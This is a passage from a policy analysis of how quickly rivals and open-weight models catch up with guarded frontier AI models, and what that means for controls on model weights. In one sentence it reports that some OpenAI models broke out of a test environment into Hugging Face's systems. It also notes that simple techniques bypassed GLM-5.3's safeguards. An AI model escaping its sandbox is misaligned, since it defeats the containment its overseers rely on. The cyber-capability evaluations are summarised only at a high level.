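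The wait is quite different for a small group. If the guarded model took 10^26 operations to train, a group with 116 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second could do a hundredth of that in 100 days of continuous running. It would have to wait until the compute needed had fallen a hundredfold before starting. That would take about 50 months at the low end of the working range (3× a year) and about 18 months at the high end (20× a year).

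### How far behind the followers are

Evaluators measure the lag by finding the earliest closed model that scored as well as a given open-weight one and counting the time between them. Raschka counts from the closed model's release to the day the open model's weights became public, using an index that puts models from different years on one scale. Epoch AI uses its own capabilities index, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of it that covers only hacking ability. CAISI and UK AISI run their own tests, some with questions they keep private.

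| Evaluator | Follower | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Overall capability | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | Overall capability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Overall capability | 6 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
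| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | Overall capability | 64 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | Overall capability | 175 days |

DeepSeek and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, are Chinese, so most of these figures measure China's lag as well as that of open-weight models. Most also measure the lag on the day of release, when a follower is closest. Raschka shows how the gap widens afterwards. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December because no better open-weight model had replaced it.

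The lags have probably shrunk since 2024, but not steadily. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 Epoch AI estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* used outside data to put the gap at four to eight months. Epoch AI's estimate was about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. On hacking, UK AISI found that open-weight models from January to September 2025 trailed by 6 to 10 months. The later range of 4 to 7 months comes from the same evaluator, so the gap did narrow. Raschka's figures for individual flagship models show no clear trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130.

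These lags are shorter than the formula predicts. At g = 10, a four-month lag with no delay in methods implies that the follower had nearly half the leader's compute, but the few published estimates suggest a much wider gap. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150.0 at its release on 7 August 2025, after an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 training operations. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on 27 January 2026, after an estimated 5.8 × 10^24. The actual lag was 5.7 months, whereas for this compute ratio of 11.4 the formula gives 12.7 months at g = 10 and about 7 months even at g = 60.

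Part of the mismatch may be due to error, since Epoch AI labels its compute figure for GPT-5 speculative and the Chinese model scored slightly lower. But the formula also works only if C is the least compute that could have produced the capability at the time, and a company in a hurry may use more. The case would fit a tenfold rate if the least compute that could have reached GPT-5's score in August 2025 was about 1.7 × 10^25 operations, roughly a quarter of what OpenAI is thought to have used. For a strong developer, then, the waiting times in the table are closer to upper limits than to forecasts. A small group may still have to wait longer than the table shows, because it is unlikely to train as efficiently as Moonshot.

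### Two Chinese models in the summer of 2026

Before Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights on 27 July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the evaluation platform Arena in front-end coding, which means building the visible parts of websites and apps. It came third on a broader index from Artificial Analysis. Uren notes that Moonshot itself conceded that Kimi K3 "still trails the most powerful proprietary models."

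Raschka puts the lag at 95 days. Counting back from 27 July gives 23 April, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5. James reports that the company said it relied on export-grade Nvidia chips and a second, unnamed supplier. A lag of only three months is strong evidence that general capability doesn't stay exclusive for long, even when the follower has worse hardware. The headline claim that the American lead had vanished was based on narrower tests.

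Kimi K3 was much further behind on hacking. In a joint assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) gave it 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and asked it to build attacks. It never ran code of its choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5.

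Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts and beat GLM-5.2, until then the leading open-weight model for hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes CAISI's trend lines for hacking ability since early 2025, which show American and Chinese models both improving, with the Chinese models behind throughout. By August, controls on the weights of that spring's American models would have lost most of their value against a firm that wanted cheap programming help, but would have kept some against a criminal group that needed an expert hacker.

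That changed within weeks, though the evidence differs on how much. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only trusted defenders access to Mythos Preview, because it was the first model able to build sophisticated attacks from start to finish by itself. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) announced in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that comparable models had arrived. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities of this kind, and simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. By Anthropic's reckoning, others matched its most sensitive capability about five months after it announced Mythos Preview.

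Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, did not claim that GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview, and Abdullahi (2026) used "nears" in the headline *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*. Barry's result also suggests a remaining gap. GLM-5.3 was in use by 21 August, when Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) discussed it in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*. If the lag of six to seven months is counted back from GLM-5.3's release, it reaches February at the latest, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

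An attacker may not need a model fully equal to the guarded one to do harm. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A control meant to keep this ability from criminals had already stopped working, regardless of how the models' scores compared.

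### Why benchmark gaps may be too small

How far behind a model appears can depend on the test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis index to match GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. CAISI matched it with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Z.ai placed its coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7, then two months old, and Opus 4.8. On a private programming test written by CAISI, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6, which was over four months old.

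CAISI's results illustrate how public tests can understate the gap between two models. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Mythos Preview 92.9%. On the private programming test, which asks a model to rewrite software tools in another language, they scored 41.7% and 80.1%. Training aimed at the public tests may explain part of the contrast. But scores near 100% also leave the better model little room to pull ahead, so some of the contrast may have nothing to do with whether a test is public or private.

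*How far behind are open models?*, a broader comparison using 17 benchmarks and about 110 data points, also found that open-weight models lag, by 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on public ones. The gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out. Yet Cloutier and colleagues say that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that customers pay for. If they are right, open models were still far behind in practical use when their benchmark scores were closest.

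The longer figures are also partly a result of how that analysis defines a gap. It records one whenever an open model crosses a threshold that a closed model crossed earlier. *How far behind are open models* explains that one data point puts Kimi K2.5 ten months behind because it was the first open model to cross an old threshold, even though the model as a whole was closer to the frontier than that.

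The gap may also be wider on long tasks. UK AISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind on 70 short hacking exercises, but nearly seven months behind on simulated attacks that require many steps. The institute treats the second result as weaker evidence because it had fewer simulations. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them, which would make the measured gap too large.

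In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) calls public benchmarks a very poor measure of what models can do. They still have some value for judging weight controls, because a model that does well on them is usually useful for something. But if private tests are more accurate, the time before a model truly equivalent to the guarded one appears could be about twice what the public rankings imply.

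### Models that nobody outside has tested

Every lag above starts with a public release or announcement, but a shelf life starts when training ends. If the leader keeps a finished model to itself before releasing it, the model's shelf life against everyone who can run an open-weight equivalent is that wait plus the lag between the two releases. OpenAI's o3 gives an idea of how long the wait can be. Epoch AI dates its publication to 20 December 2024 and its release to 16 April 2025, 117 days later, though the released version may have differed from the earlier one. If a model with a similar wait had the 95-day public lag between GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3, its shelf life would be seven months instead of three.

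With a public lag of 2 to 8 months and a further wait of up to 4, it takes roughly 2 to 12 months before anyone with rented chips can run an equivalent of a guarded model. Private tests would lengthen that somewhat, but it is still much shorter than the 18 to 50 months the small group would have to wait to start its own training run. For such groups, the control is therefore likely to stop having an effect when an equivalent is published.

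L can't be measured for models that stay inside the company. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Uren, one of them was an unreleased model more capable than anything OpenAI offered at the time. Anthropic's loss curve also ends with a model that the company hasn't released. Public rankings may therefore give the least information about the weights that governments most want to protect.

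Followers can also hold back their models. If a rival finishes an equivalent b months before showing it, the shelf life against that rival is only L + a − b. For Kimi K3, at least 11 days passed between the launch and the planned publication of the weights, and Moonshot must have had the model for some time before the launch. A military laboratory might never announce its model, so a government could keep enforcing a control against it long after the laboratory had built an equivalent.

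## Whether the efficiency gains reach rivals

The waiting times in the last section's table are based on the assumptions that every improvement reaches the rival at once and saves it the same share of compute as it saves the leader. Both assumptions favour the rival. Developers keep some of their methods and data secret, and some methods save much less on a small training run than on a large one. Even a rival that had all the methods and data would need enough chips to use them.

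### Methods that work best at large scale

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, the source of the usual estimate that better algorithms make training 3× as efficient each year, put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000×. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions produced that gain. They began with ablations, experiments that replace one part of a modern design with an older version and measure how much more compute the model then needs. Their test model had only 3.6 million parameters. Most of the improvements were small. Replacing the original way of encoding word order with a newer one made training 1.44 times as efficient, and newer schedules for the size of the training steps gained less than 5%.

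The gains didn't multiply either. The separate results implied that undoing four improvements at once would make training 3.43 times less efficient, but the measured figure was 1.33. The paper suggests this is because the parts of a design depend on one another, as a Model T engine might run worse in a modern car than in a Model T. Papers that introduce an improvement also tend to report larger gains than later papers that test it. A rival that adopts published methods therefore can't expect to save as much as the reported gains imply.

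The team then trained two designs, the long short-term memory network (LSTM) and the transformer, at a range of sizes. The LSTM, a leading design before 2017, processes text one token after another. The transformer, which nearly all current language models use, processes all the tokens of a passage at once. To reach a loss of 5.3, the transformer needed about 10^15 operations and the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute. To reach the more demanding loss of 4.4, the LSTM needed 26 times as much compute as the transformer.

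To estimate the gap for real models, Gundlach and colleagues fitted curves to their results and extended them to 2 × 10^23 operations, the scale they took as the frontier for 2025. At that scale, the total efficiency gain over an LSTM is 21,400×. Replacing LSTMs with early transformers accounts for 846×. Chinchilla, a 2022 finding about how to split compute between model size and training text, accounts for nearly 10×. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 91% of the total.

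The largest model in the experiment had 29 million parameters, and the result depends on extending the curves about six orders of magnitude beyond the largest training run, so a small error in either slope would change it greatly. The team also concedes that better settings for the LSTM could have narrowed the gap. In earlier work the team cites, Droppo and Elibol found the same pattern in speech models, but Bansal and colleagues saw little difference between designs.

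If the extrapolation is right, the transformer's advantage grew about 2.5-fold, on average, with each tenfold increase in compute, so a developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute would have got only about a sixth of the leader's saving. The paper concludes that algorithmic progress has helped large developers more than small ones.

The savings from transformers and Chinchilla depend on scale, but this matters less for future catch-up than it may seem, because both are public and every serious rival already uses them. It is unclear how far newer methods also depend on scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a method that cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 operations and 4 at 10^25. Someone training at 10^20 would hardly notice the saving. But a rival that waits until matching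 a 10^26-operation model takes a hundredth of the compute will train at 10^24, where the method would cut compute by a factor of about 3 if the saving rises steadily between Davidson's two points.

Measured yearly efficiency gains also depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer that trains the same design every year with a growing budget. Its efficiency appears to rise by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer. Some of the progress that researchers have measured against old baselines may therefore come from the leaders' budgets growing about 4.2× a year, and a rival with a flat budget would miss that part.

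Davidson thinks this distortion is small when a company compares its models from one year to the next. Suppose a company trains with 10^25 operations in 2025 and 3 × 10^25 in 2026, and its old methods would have needed 10^26 to match the newer model. The new methods then appear to reduce the compute needed by a factor of 3.3, but at the old scale of 10^25 the factor might be 2.5. Davidson was writing about whether AI research could speed itself up without more chips, but the same arithmetic applies to a rival whose compute stays flat. The savings probably shrink more for a rival with a hundredth of the leader's compute than for one with a third.

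Catch-up estimates such as Scher's are less vulnerable to this problem, because they compare the compute that developers used for real models and need no old baseline. But most of the developers who set those records were well funded, so a poorer rival may improve its efficiency more slowly. A rival with a hundredth of the guarded model's compute would wait 31 months instead of 24 if the compute it needed to match that model fell by 6× a year rather than 10×.

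### DeepSeek-V3 and the need for chips

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) sorts methods by comparing each with its predecessor at low and high compute. Compute-independent methods give similar gains at both levels, while compute-dependent methods help a lot at high compute but do little good, or even harm, at low compute. The paper classes rotary embeddings (the newer way of encoding word order) as compute-independent and the transformer as compute-dependent.

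They tested some of these methods on two sizes of nanoGPT, a small open-source language model. The compute-independent methods together improved efficiency by up to 3.5×. The compute-dependent methods made the smaller model worse and left the larger one about level with the baseline. Their disadvantage shrank with size, but neither model reached the scale at which these methods are supposed to improve efficiency. For evidence at that scale, the paper relies on other developers' published results.

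A rival with few chips might see a compute-dependent method fail on a small model and wrongly discard it. If an insider then revealed, even in one sentence, that a leading laboratory used the method in a large run, the rival would know to try again and could avoid an expensive experiment.

The paper's main example is DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024. DeepSeek reported training it in 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, weaker versions of Nvidia's H100 chip made for the Chinese market. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which performed about as well or worse, took 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s, about eleven times as many.

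Sanderson and colleagues warn that the chips differed, that DeepSeek changed several methods at once, and that some people doubt its figures. The comparison with Llama also favors DeepSeek, since Shah suspected the developers of Llama and one other model of making up for inefficient methods with extra compute. Even if the true gain was well below elevenfold, DeepSeek-V3 is good evidence that a large company can get close to the frontier under export controls on chips.

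DeepSeek used mixture of experts, which divides part of a model into many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token, so the model can have far more parameters without a matching rise in computation. Sanderson and colleagues use a figure of about 7× for the saving, from a comparison that held the computation per token equal, while Gundlach and colleagues reviewed several studies and put it at 2× or less. Sanderson and colleagues class the method as compute-dependent, with its largest benefits above 10^23 operations. It also requires fast connections between chips and enough memory to hold all the sub-networks, so a small group could read exactly how DeepSeek did this and still lack the equipment to benefit.

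A group with 100 chips would need more than three years to do 2.788 million chip-hours of work, which about 1,900 chips could do in 60 days. DeepSeek's chief executive said that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. So a few large companies and states have the remaining inputs, although chip controls hamper even them, but most small groups will lack those inputs until the compute requirement falls much further.

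### Gains from data

How easily efficiency gains spread depends on data as well as algorithms. The experiment with public recipes and datasets described earlier found a 12× gain from better data and 3.7× from better models. Its recipes ranged from GPT-2's, for 2019, to that of OLMo-2, an open model, for 2025. Its first dataset held about nine billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The last, UltraFineWeb, was far larger, and its makers had trained a classifier to choose the pages most likely to improve a model.

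The experimenters couldn't compare loss between models trained on different datasets, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. They trained models at five compute budgets, from 10^17 to 10^19 operations. Together, the newest recipe and the newest dataset improved efficiency by 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years. That is much less than the 44× that multiplying the separate gains would give.

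They also trained every recipe on every dataset at a single budget. Separate effects for the recipe and the dataset explained 88% of the variation in scores, so a good dataset mostly helped whichever recipe they used. A rival could therefore benefit from better data without knowing the leader's methods. The datasets were all public, so anyone with the necessary chips could use them as soon as they came out.

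Data probably matters less at the scale of a guarded model than it does for small models. Small models have little capacity, so they benefit from carefully chosen training text. A large model can absorb a lot of mediocre text, and strict filtering may leave so little text that the developer has to repeat it many times. The experiment also left out the data that leading companies are most likely to keep private, such as expert-written examples, synthetic text and material for post-training. Some of the best data may therefore reach rivals much more slowly than the public datasets did.

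*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that improvements in data account for most of what is called algorithmic progress, but points to signs that algorithms have begun to matter more again. Its examples include reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers, and a more efficient attention mechanism from DeepSeek. Even reinforcement learning depended partly on data, because it began to work only once ordinary training had made models good enough to earn some rewards.

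### How rivals learn the methods

Efficiency gains reach rivals fastest through publication, because a paper or public dataset is available to all of them on the same day. Open-weight models also reveal part of how they were made. Anyone who downloads one can see its architecture, including the number and size of its layers, but not the text it was trained on or the experiments that failed.

Staff who change companies take methods with them. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, an essay on protecting AI systems from theft, Brundage observes that people change employers all the time and that an algorithmic secret is easy to remember and takes only a sentence or two to pass on. Spies can also exploit how easy these secrets are to pass on.

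Rivals can sometimes learn enough from a product to pursue a similar approach. DeepSeek trained R1 with reinforcement learning to produce longer chains of reasoning, much as OpenAI had demonstrated with o1 a few months earlier. DeepSeek may already have been working on the idea, so the case doesn't prove that it copied anything, but other laboratories can at least learn from a public success which direction is worth funding.

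The lags in the last section give a rough upper limit on how long methods take to reach rivals. Kimi K2.5 came out 5.7 months after GPT-5 with nearly the same score, so Moonshot had whatever methods it needed by then. It may have invented some of them itself, but that makes no difference to what guarding GPT-5's weights can achieve. For the strongest followers, then, the premise that methods spread is largely true of general capability. The evidence is weaker for small groups, which can hire fewer experienced staff and have fewer people able to turn a hint into a working training run.

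### Distillation

In distillation, a rival trains its own model on a large number of answers from the leader's model, and it doesn't need to know the leader's methods. The answers are useful because the leader has already paid for the training that made them good. Rivals can collect them through paid API access, which the American rule of 2025 left open. A company could therefore have complied fully with that rule and still sold its rivals the material to train a competing model.

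The saving from distillation begins only when the leader's model exists and outsiders can use it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three strategies for a laboratory with little compute: innovate faster than richer competitors, replicate their methods, or train on their models' outputs. Only faster innovation gives it a chance of overtaking them. Outsiders can't distill a model that the leader keeps to itself, which is one more reason unreleased models may stay competitive for longer than public rankings suggest.

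Some of the measured fall in costs may depend on leading developers continuing to train expensive models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* accepts the estimate that the cost of running a model of fixed ability falls about 3× a year, but attributes most of that fall to distillation. If distillation also accounts for much of the fall in training compute, rivals would catch up more slowly if the leaders stopped training these models or selling access to them.

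How much a follower gains from distillation, or training on the outputs of a leader's model, depends on where the leader's advantage comes from. Those outputs contain much of what the model learned from its data, but little about its training settings or the engineering that keeps a very large run stable. If most of the advantage comes from data, distillation removes much of it, which would help explain why open-weight models trail the leading models by only a few months.

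Brundage thinks people sometimes overrate distillation. Shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, he noted that R1 was weaker than OpenAI's best models on various benchmarks, even if DeepSeek had trained it partly on o1's outputs, which nobody had conclusively shown. Trailing developers have since come closer to the frontier, but that alone doesn't show how much distillation helped them.

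The abilities that worry governments may be harder to copy through distillation, because a leading model that refuses dangerous requests gives rivals few examples to learn from. In July 2026, Kimi K3's results were close to the frontier in web programming and far behind it in hacking. This gap fits that explanation, but it could also mean that the company focused on programming. Blocking distillation altogether is difficult, as Brundage says, because the obvious defences make the product less useful to honest customers.

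### Whether to guard secrets before weights

If methods and data let rivals catch up, laboratories should arguably protect their training secrets first, rather than reserve the strictest security for the weights. A stolen training method can make every model a rival trains more efficient until a better method replaces it, while stolen weights give the rival one model that will soon be out of date.

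The formula for the wait can be used to compare stealing the methods with stealing the weights. If compute requirements fall tenfold a year and new methods take six months to reach a rival, a rival with a tenth of the guarded model's compute has to wait 18 months before it can start training. Stealing the methods cuts the wait to 12 months, and stealing the weights removes it. Theft of the weights is therefore the greater loss for that model, but a spy who keeps sending home new methods also takes six months off the wait for every later model.

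Keeping efficiency gains secret delays a rival less if the rival's compute is growing. If that compute doubles each year, each extra month of secrecy delays the rival by about three weeks.

Keeping methods secret and guarding weights also support each other. The longer a method stays secret, the longer a guarded model stays out of rivals' reach. Because money and political effort are limited, Brundage argues for prioritizing weights. The weights of a large model take up terabytes, and few employees need direct access to them, so a company can limit how fast data leaves the building without stopping most of its staff from working. But an employee can leave with any method they can remember. Brundage accepts that some methods are worth protecting for a time, but expects that protecting a large share of them would be too burdensome.

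Protecting secrets slows research. A company that divides information between teams has fewer people looking at each problem, and staff who find the rules unbearable can move to a competitor. Requiring security clearances for everyone would exclude many of the foreign researchers American laboratories depend on. Brundage also replies that secrets have value only when somebody uses them on computing hardware, which is easier for governments to control than the secrets themselves.

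Secrets are also harder than weights to define in law. The American rule could identify controlled weights by one number, the 10^26 operations used to train them. A ban on sharing "methods that make training more efficient" would cover much of ordinary machine-learning research. A regulator could list specific methods instead, but it would first have to know them, and a precise public list would reveal them.

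A law could require a company to secure its private datasets in much the same way as its model weights, since both are files. A trillion tokens of text, at about four bytes each, take up four terabytes. Securing a dataset would stop a thief from copying it, but a customer could still recover some of its value by distilling a model trained on it.

Secrecy also makes outside scrutiny harder. In autumn 2026 Anthropic opened its internal records to METR so that METR could estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the access covered pretraining, reinforcement learning, training compute, the test scores of unreleased models, and interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of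 roughly 1.3× to 3×. It attributed most of the acceleration, with substantial uncertainty, to the use of AI in research.

The public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits much of the reasoning. It discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers." METR could state its main conclusions freely and report which of them depended on redacted material. It couldn't always explain what the material was, because describing some redactions clearly would have revealed the redacted information.

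A British parliamentary committee then asked about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) replied for the company that it could not provide the unredacted report, and accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but thought them acceptable if they were necessary to get the report at all, and suggested that Congress subpoena the company.

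The redactions are weak evidence against the premise that methods reach rivals quickly. Anthropic would gain little from hiding what its competitors already knew, but the letter also calls the information commercially sensitive, and a company may guard even a few weeks' lead. The redactions more clearly harm the public, because legislators have to decide how to respond to a claim of rapid acceleration without seeing the best evidence for it.

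METR's finding also weakens the case for protecting secrets ahead of weights. If AI systems now do much of the work of finding better methods, a thief who stole the weights of such a system and had enough chips could use it to find new methods, and would depend less on learning the secrets of the company that trained it.

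## Reaching a capability and catching up with the leader are different things

The fourth premise of the expiry argument is that it matters whether rivals reach a capability, not how far behind the leader they are when they do. Whether this is true depends on the harm the control is meant to prevent. A group that wants to build a biological weapon needs a model good enough to help, whether or not a better one exists. But a navy that uses last year's model to hide its submarines may lose them to an opponent that uses a newer model to find them.

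### The access effect and the performance effect

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives a simple model of what happens as training gets cheaper. A developer invests i dollars. Hardware prices determine how many operations the money buys, b = f_h(i), and the available methods determine the performance those operations produce, p = f_a(b). Combining the two gives p = f_c(i), the performance a given investment buys. Performance is a directly measurable quantity, such as loss. A capability is a real-world problem that an AI model can solve, and it may appear suddenly as performance improves.

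Cheaper chips and better methods both push the curve f_c upwards over time. The investment needed to reach a given level of performance falls, so more actors can afford it, which is called the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance a developer can get from a given investment also rises. This performance effect benefits the richest developer as much as anyone.

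The model has three actors: a large investor, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual. Each keeps its annual spending constant, gets every improvement immediately, and uses only models it has trained itself. As training becomes more efficient, the large investor reaches some capability X first, then the company, then the individual. But *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz's summary of the same work, points out that by the time the company has X, the large investor may already have a more dangerous capability Y.

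Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the leader trains each year's model with 10^26 operations and the follower with 10^25. The compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold a year for both, and every tenfold gain in compute or efficiency adds ten points to a capability score.

| | Leader's score | Follower's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 150 | 140 | 10 |
| A year later, same budgets | 160 | 150 | 10 |
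| A year later, leader's budget tripled | 165 | 150 | 15 |

After a year the follower scores 150, the same as the model whose weights the leader has been guarding, so stealing those weights would no longer help it. But the leader is still ten points ahead, and stealing the weights of its new model would save the follower another year.

The last row drops the assumption of constant budgets, which Pilz and colleagues themselves consider unrealistic. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. Leaders also stay ahead by keeping some methods to themselves, and several design their own chips. Others can catch up when performance nears a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so the leaders had almost no room to improve and everyone else could draw level.

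Real scores also show that open-weight models can reach an old level without closing the gap. In the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, DeepSeek-R1 scored 139.3 in January 2025, three points below OpenAI's o1, the best closed model at the time. In July, about seven months after o1's release, an open-weight model from Alibaba passed o1 with 145.3. By November no open-weight model had beaten that score, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 154.0. The gap was then almost nine points, even though anyone could download a model better than o1. Kimi K2.5 reduced it to about six in January 2026. Each score is uncertain by several points, and the ranges for R1 and o1 overlap, so the gap at the beginning of 2025 may have been larger or smaller than three points.

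### Harms that depend on a level and harms that depend on a lead

Whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon depends mostly on its absolute level of capability. If it can guide a novice through the difficult steps, the danger exists wherever someone can run it, even after frontier models improve. Better models may help with defence, but Pilz and colleagues doubt that this always works. They suggest that even a very capable protein predictor might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker one.

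Controls on large models also don't cover some of this danger. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 operations to train, a millionth of the threshold in the American rule of 2025. Specialised tools like this could help a weapons designer even if nobody had copied or retrained a frontier language model.

Military and intelligence advantages depend much more on relative position. So do advantages in share trading and lawsuits, where one side gains only by outdoing the other, so Pilz and colleagues expect even a slightly better model to bring large rewards. But in some military uses, improvements stop mattering much beyond a certain point. Once a model translates intercepted phone calls accurately enough for an analyst, a better translator adds little, and a rival that reaches this level has most of what it needs.

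Cyberattacks belong to both groups. An attacker breaking into a hospital that hasn't updated its software needs a model above a certain level, and GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed that an open-weight model can be good enough. Against a bank whose defenders use a better model to find and repair the same flaws, the attacker's chances depend on the difference between the two models. The speed of an attack and the number of targets also matter, and neither has an obvious upper limit.

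The same shelf life therefore has different consequences for different controls. Suppose a leader finishes a model in January that can help a novice make a weapon, and somebody publishes an equivalent in July. From July on, guarding the January weights or those of any later model does nothing to prevent that harm. A military rival that downloads the equivalent in July has caught up with the January model, but by then the leader has a newer one. If the leader guards that one too, the rival remains six months behind, and the policy can keep working for years after the January weights have lost their value.

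This works only if the leader keeps improving and the control covers each new model. The control also has to succeed every time, because a thief who copies the latest weights immediately eliminates the leader's advantage from that model. Premise 4 is therefore close to true for biological weapons and mostly false for military competition. For hacking, whether it holds depends on how well the target defends itself.

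### The argument that cheap models converge on the best ones

A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has argued that the leader's advantage eventually shrinks even if it keeps raising its spending. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compared a frontier developer with a "meek" one that never spends more than $1,000 on a training run. Both start with that budget, which buys about 10^20 operations. They assumed that

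loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7,

where C is effective compute, the number of operations adjusted for improvements in methods. Each year a dollar buys 1.4× as many operations, and better methods make each operation worth 2.8× as much. Both developers get these gains in full. The frontier developer also increases its spending 3.57× a year, so its effective compute grows about 14× a year, against 3.9× for the meek one.

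The frontier developer's lead grows at first. But neither developer can get below a loss of 1.7, and each tenfold increase in compute improves a model less as it nears that floor. With these numbers, the gap in loss peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years. After ten years it is down to 0.09, even though the frontier developer is then spending about 340,000 times as much. The timing depends heavily on the exponent. With an older estimate of 0.057 instead of 0.155, the gap peaks after about ten years.

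The evidence in the paper is mixed. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens to use had come much closer to the best models, but this compares the cost of running models, not training them. For training, Gundlach and colleagues had to use parameter count as a rough stand-in for compute, and the gap seemed to be constant or growing. They were also unsure that their argument would hold for reinforcement learning, models trained on synthetic data, or contests in which opponents look for each other's weaknesses.

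*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, narrows the claim. It proves that the gap always disappears in the long run on a measure with an upper limit, such as a test score that can't exceed 100%. On a measure without an upper limit, and under mild conditions, the gap disappears only if the measure grows more slowly than log(log C), because the logarithm of the leader's compute grows at a steady multiple of the follower's. The gap therefore widens on a score proportional to log C, like the one in the table above, when the leader's spending grows faster.

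They illustrated this with METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes half the time. In their example the horizon of frontier models doubles every seven months. A developer with a fixed budget starts level with GPT-4 in March 2023 and then moves along the same path at about 55% of the speed. Their formulas give these values:

| | Frontier developer | Fixed budget |
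|---|---|---|
| Success on one-hour tasks, start of 2027 | 87% | 53% |
| Success on one-hour tasks, start of 2030 | 99% | 86% |
| Time horizon, start of 2027 | 9 hours | 1.2 hours |
| Time horizon, start of 2030 | 320 hours | 8 hours |

The two developers' success rates on one-hour tasks converge, but the gap in the length of task they can handle grows. Fogelson and colleagues stress that these are stylised estimates, not forecasts. Still, the estimates show that whether cheap models are catching up depends on the measure. For a threshold harm, the success rate is usually the better measure, since a novice who needs help with a fixed set of steps gains little from a model that could do a month's work unaided. It may be the wrong measure for a contest between states, where relative strength matters. In chess, for example, any cheap phone can now beat the world champion but would still lose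 to a stronger program.

If the MIT argument is right, it mainly strengthens premise 4 where the premise was already strong. It supports the claim that poorly funded developers will eventually build models good enough for many dangerous tasks, but not that they will stop losing to richer opponents.

### Testing convergence against 2026

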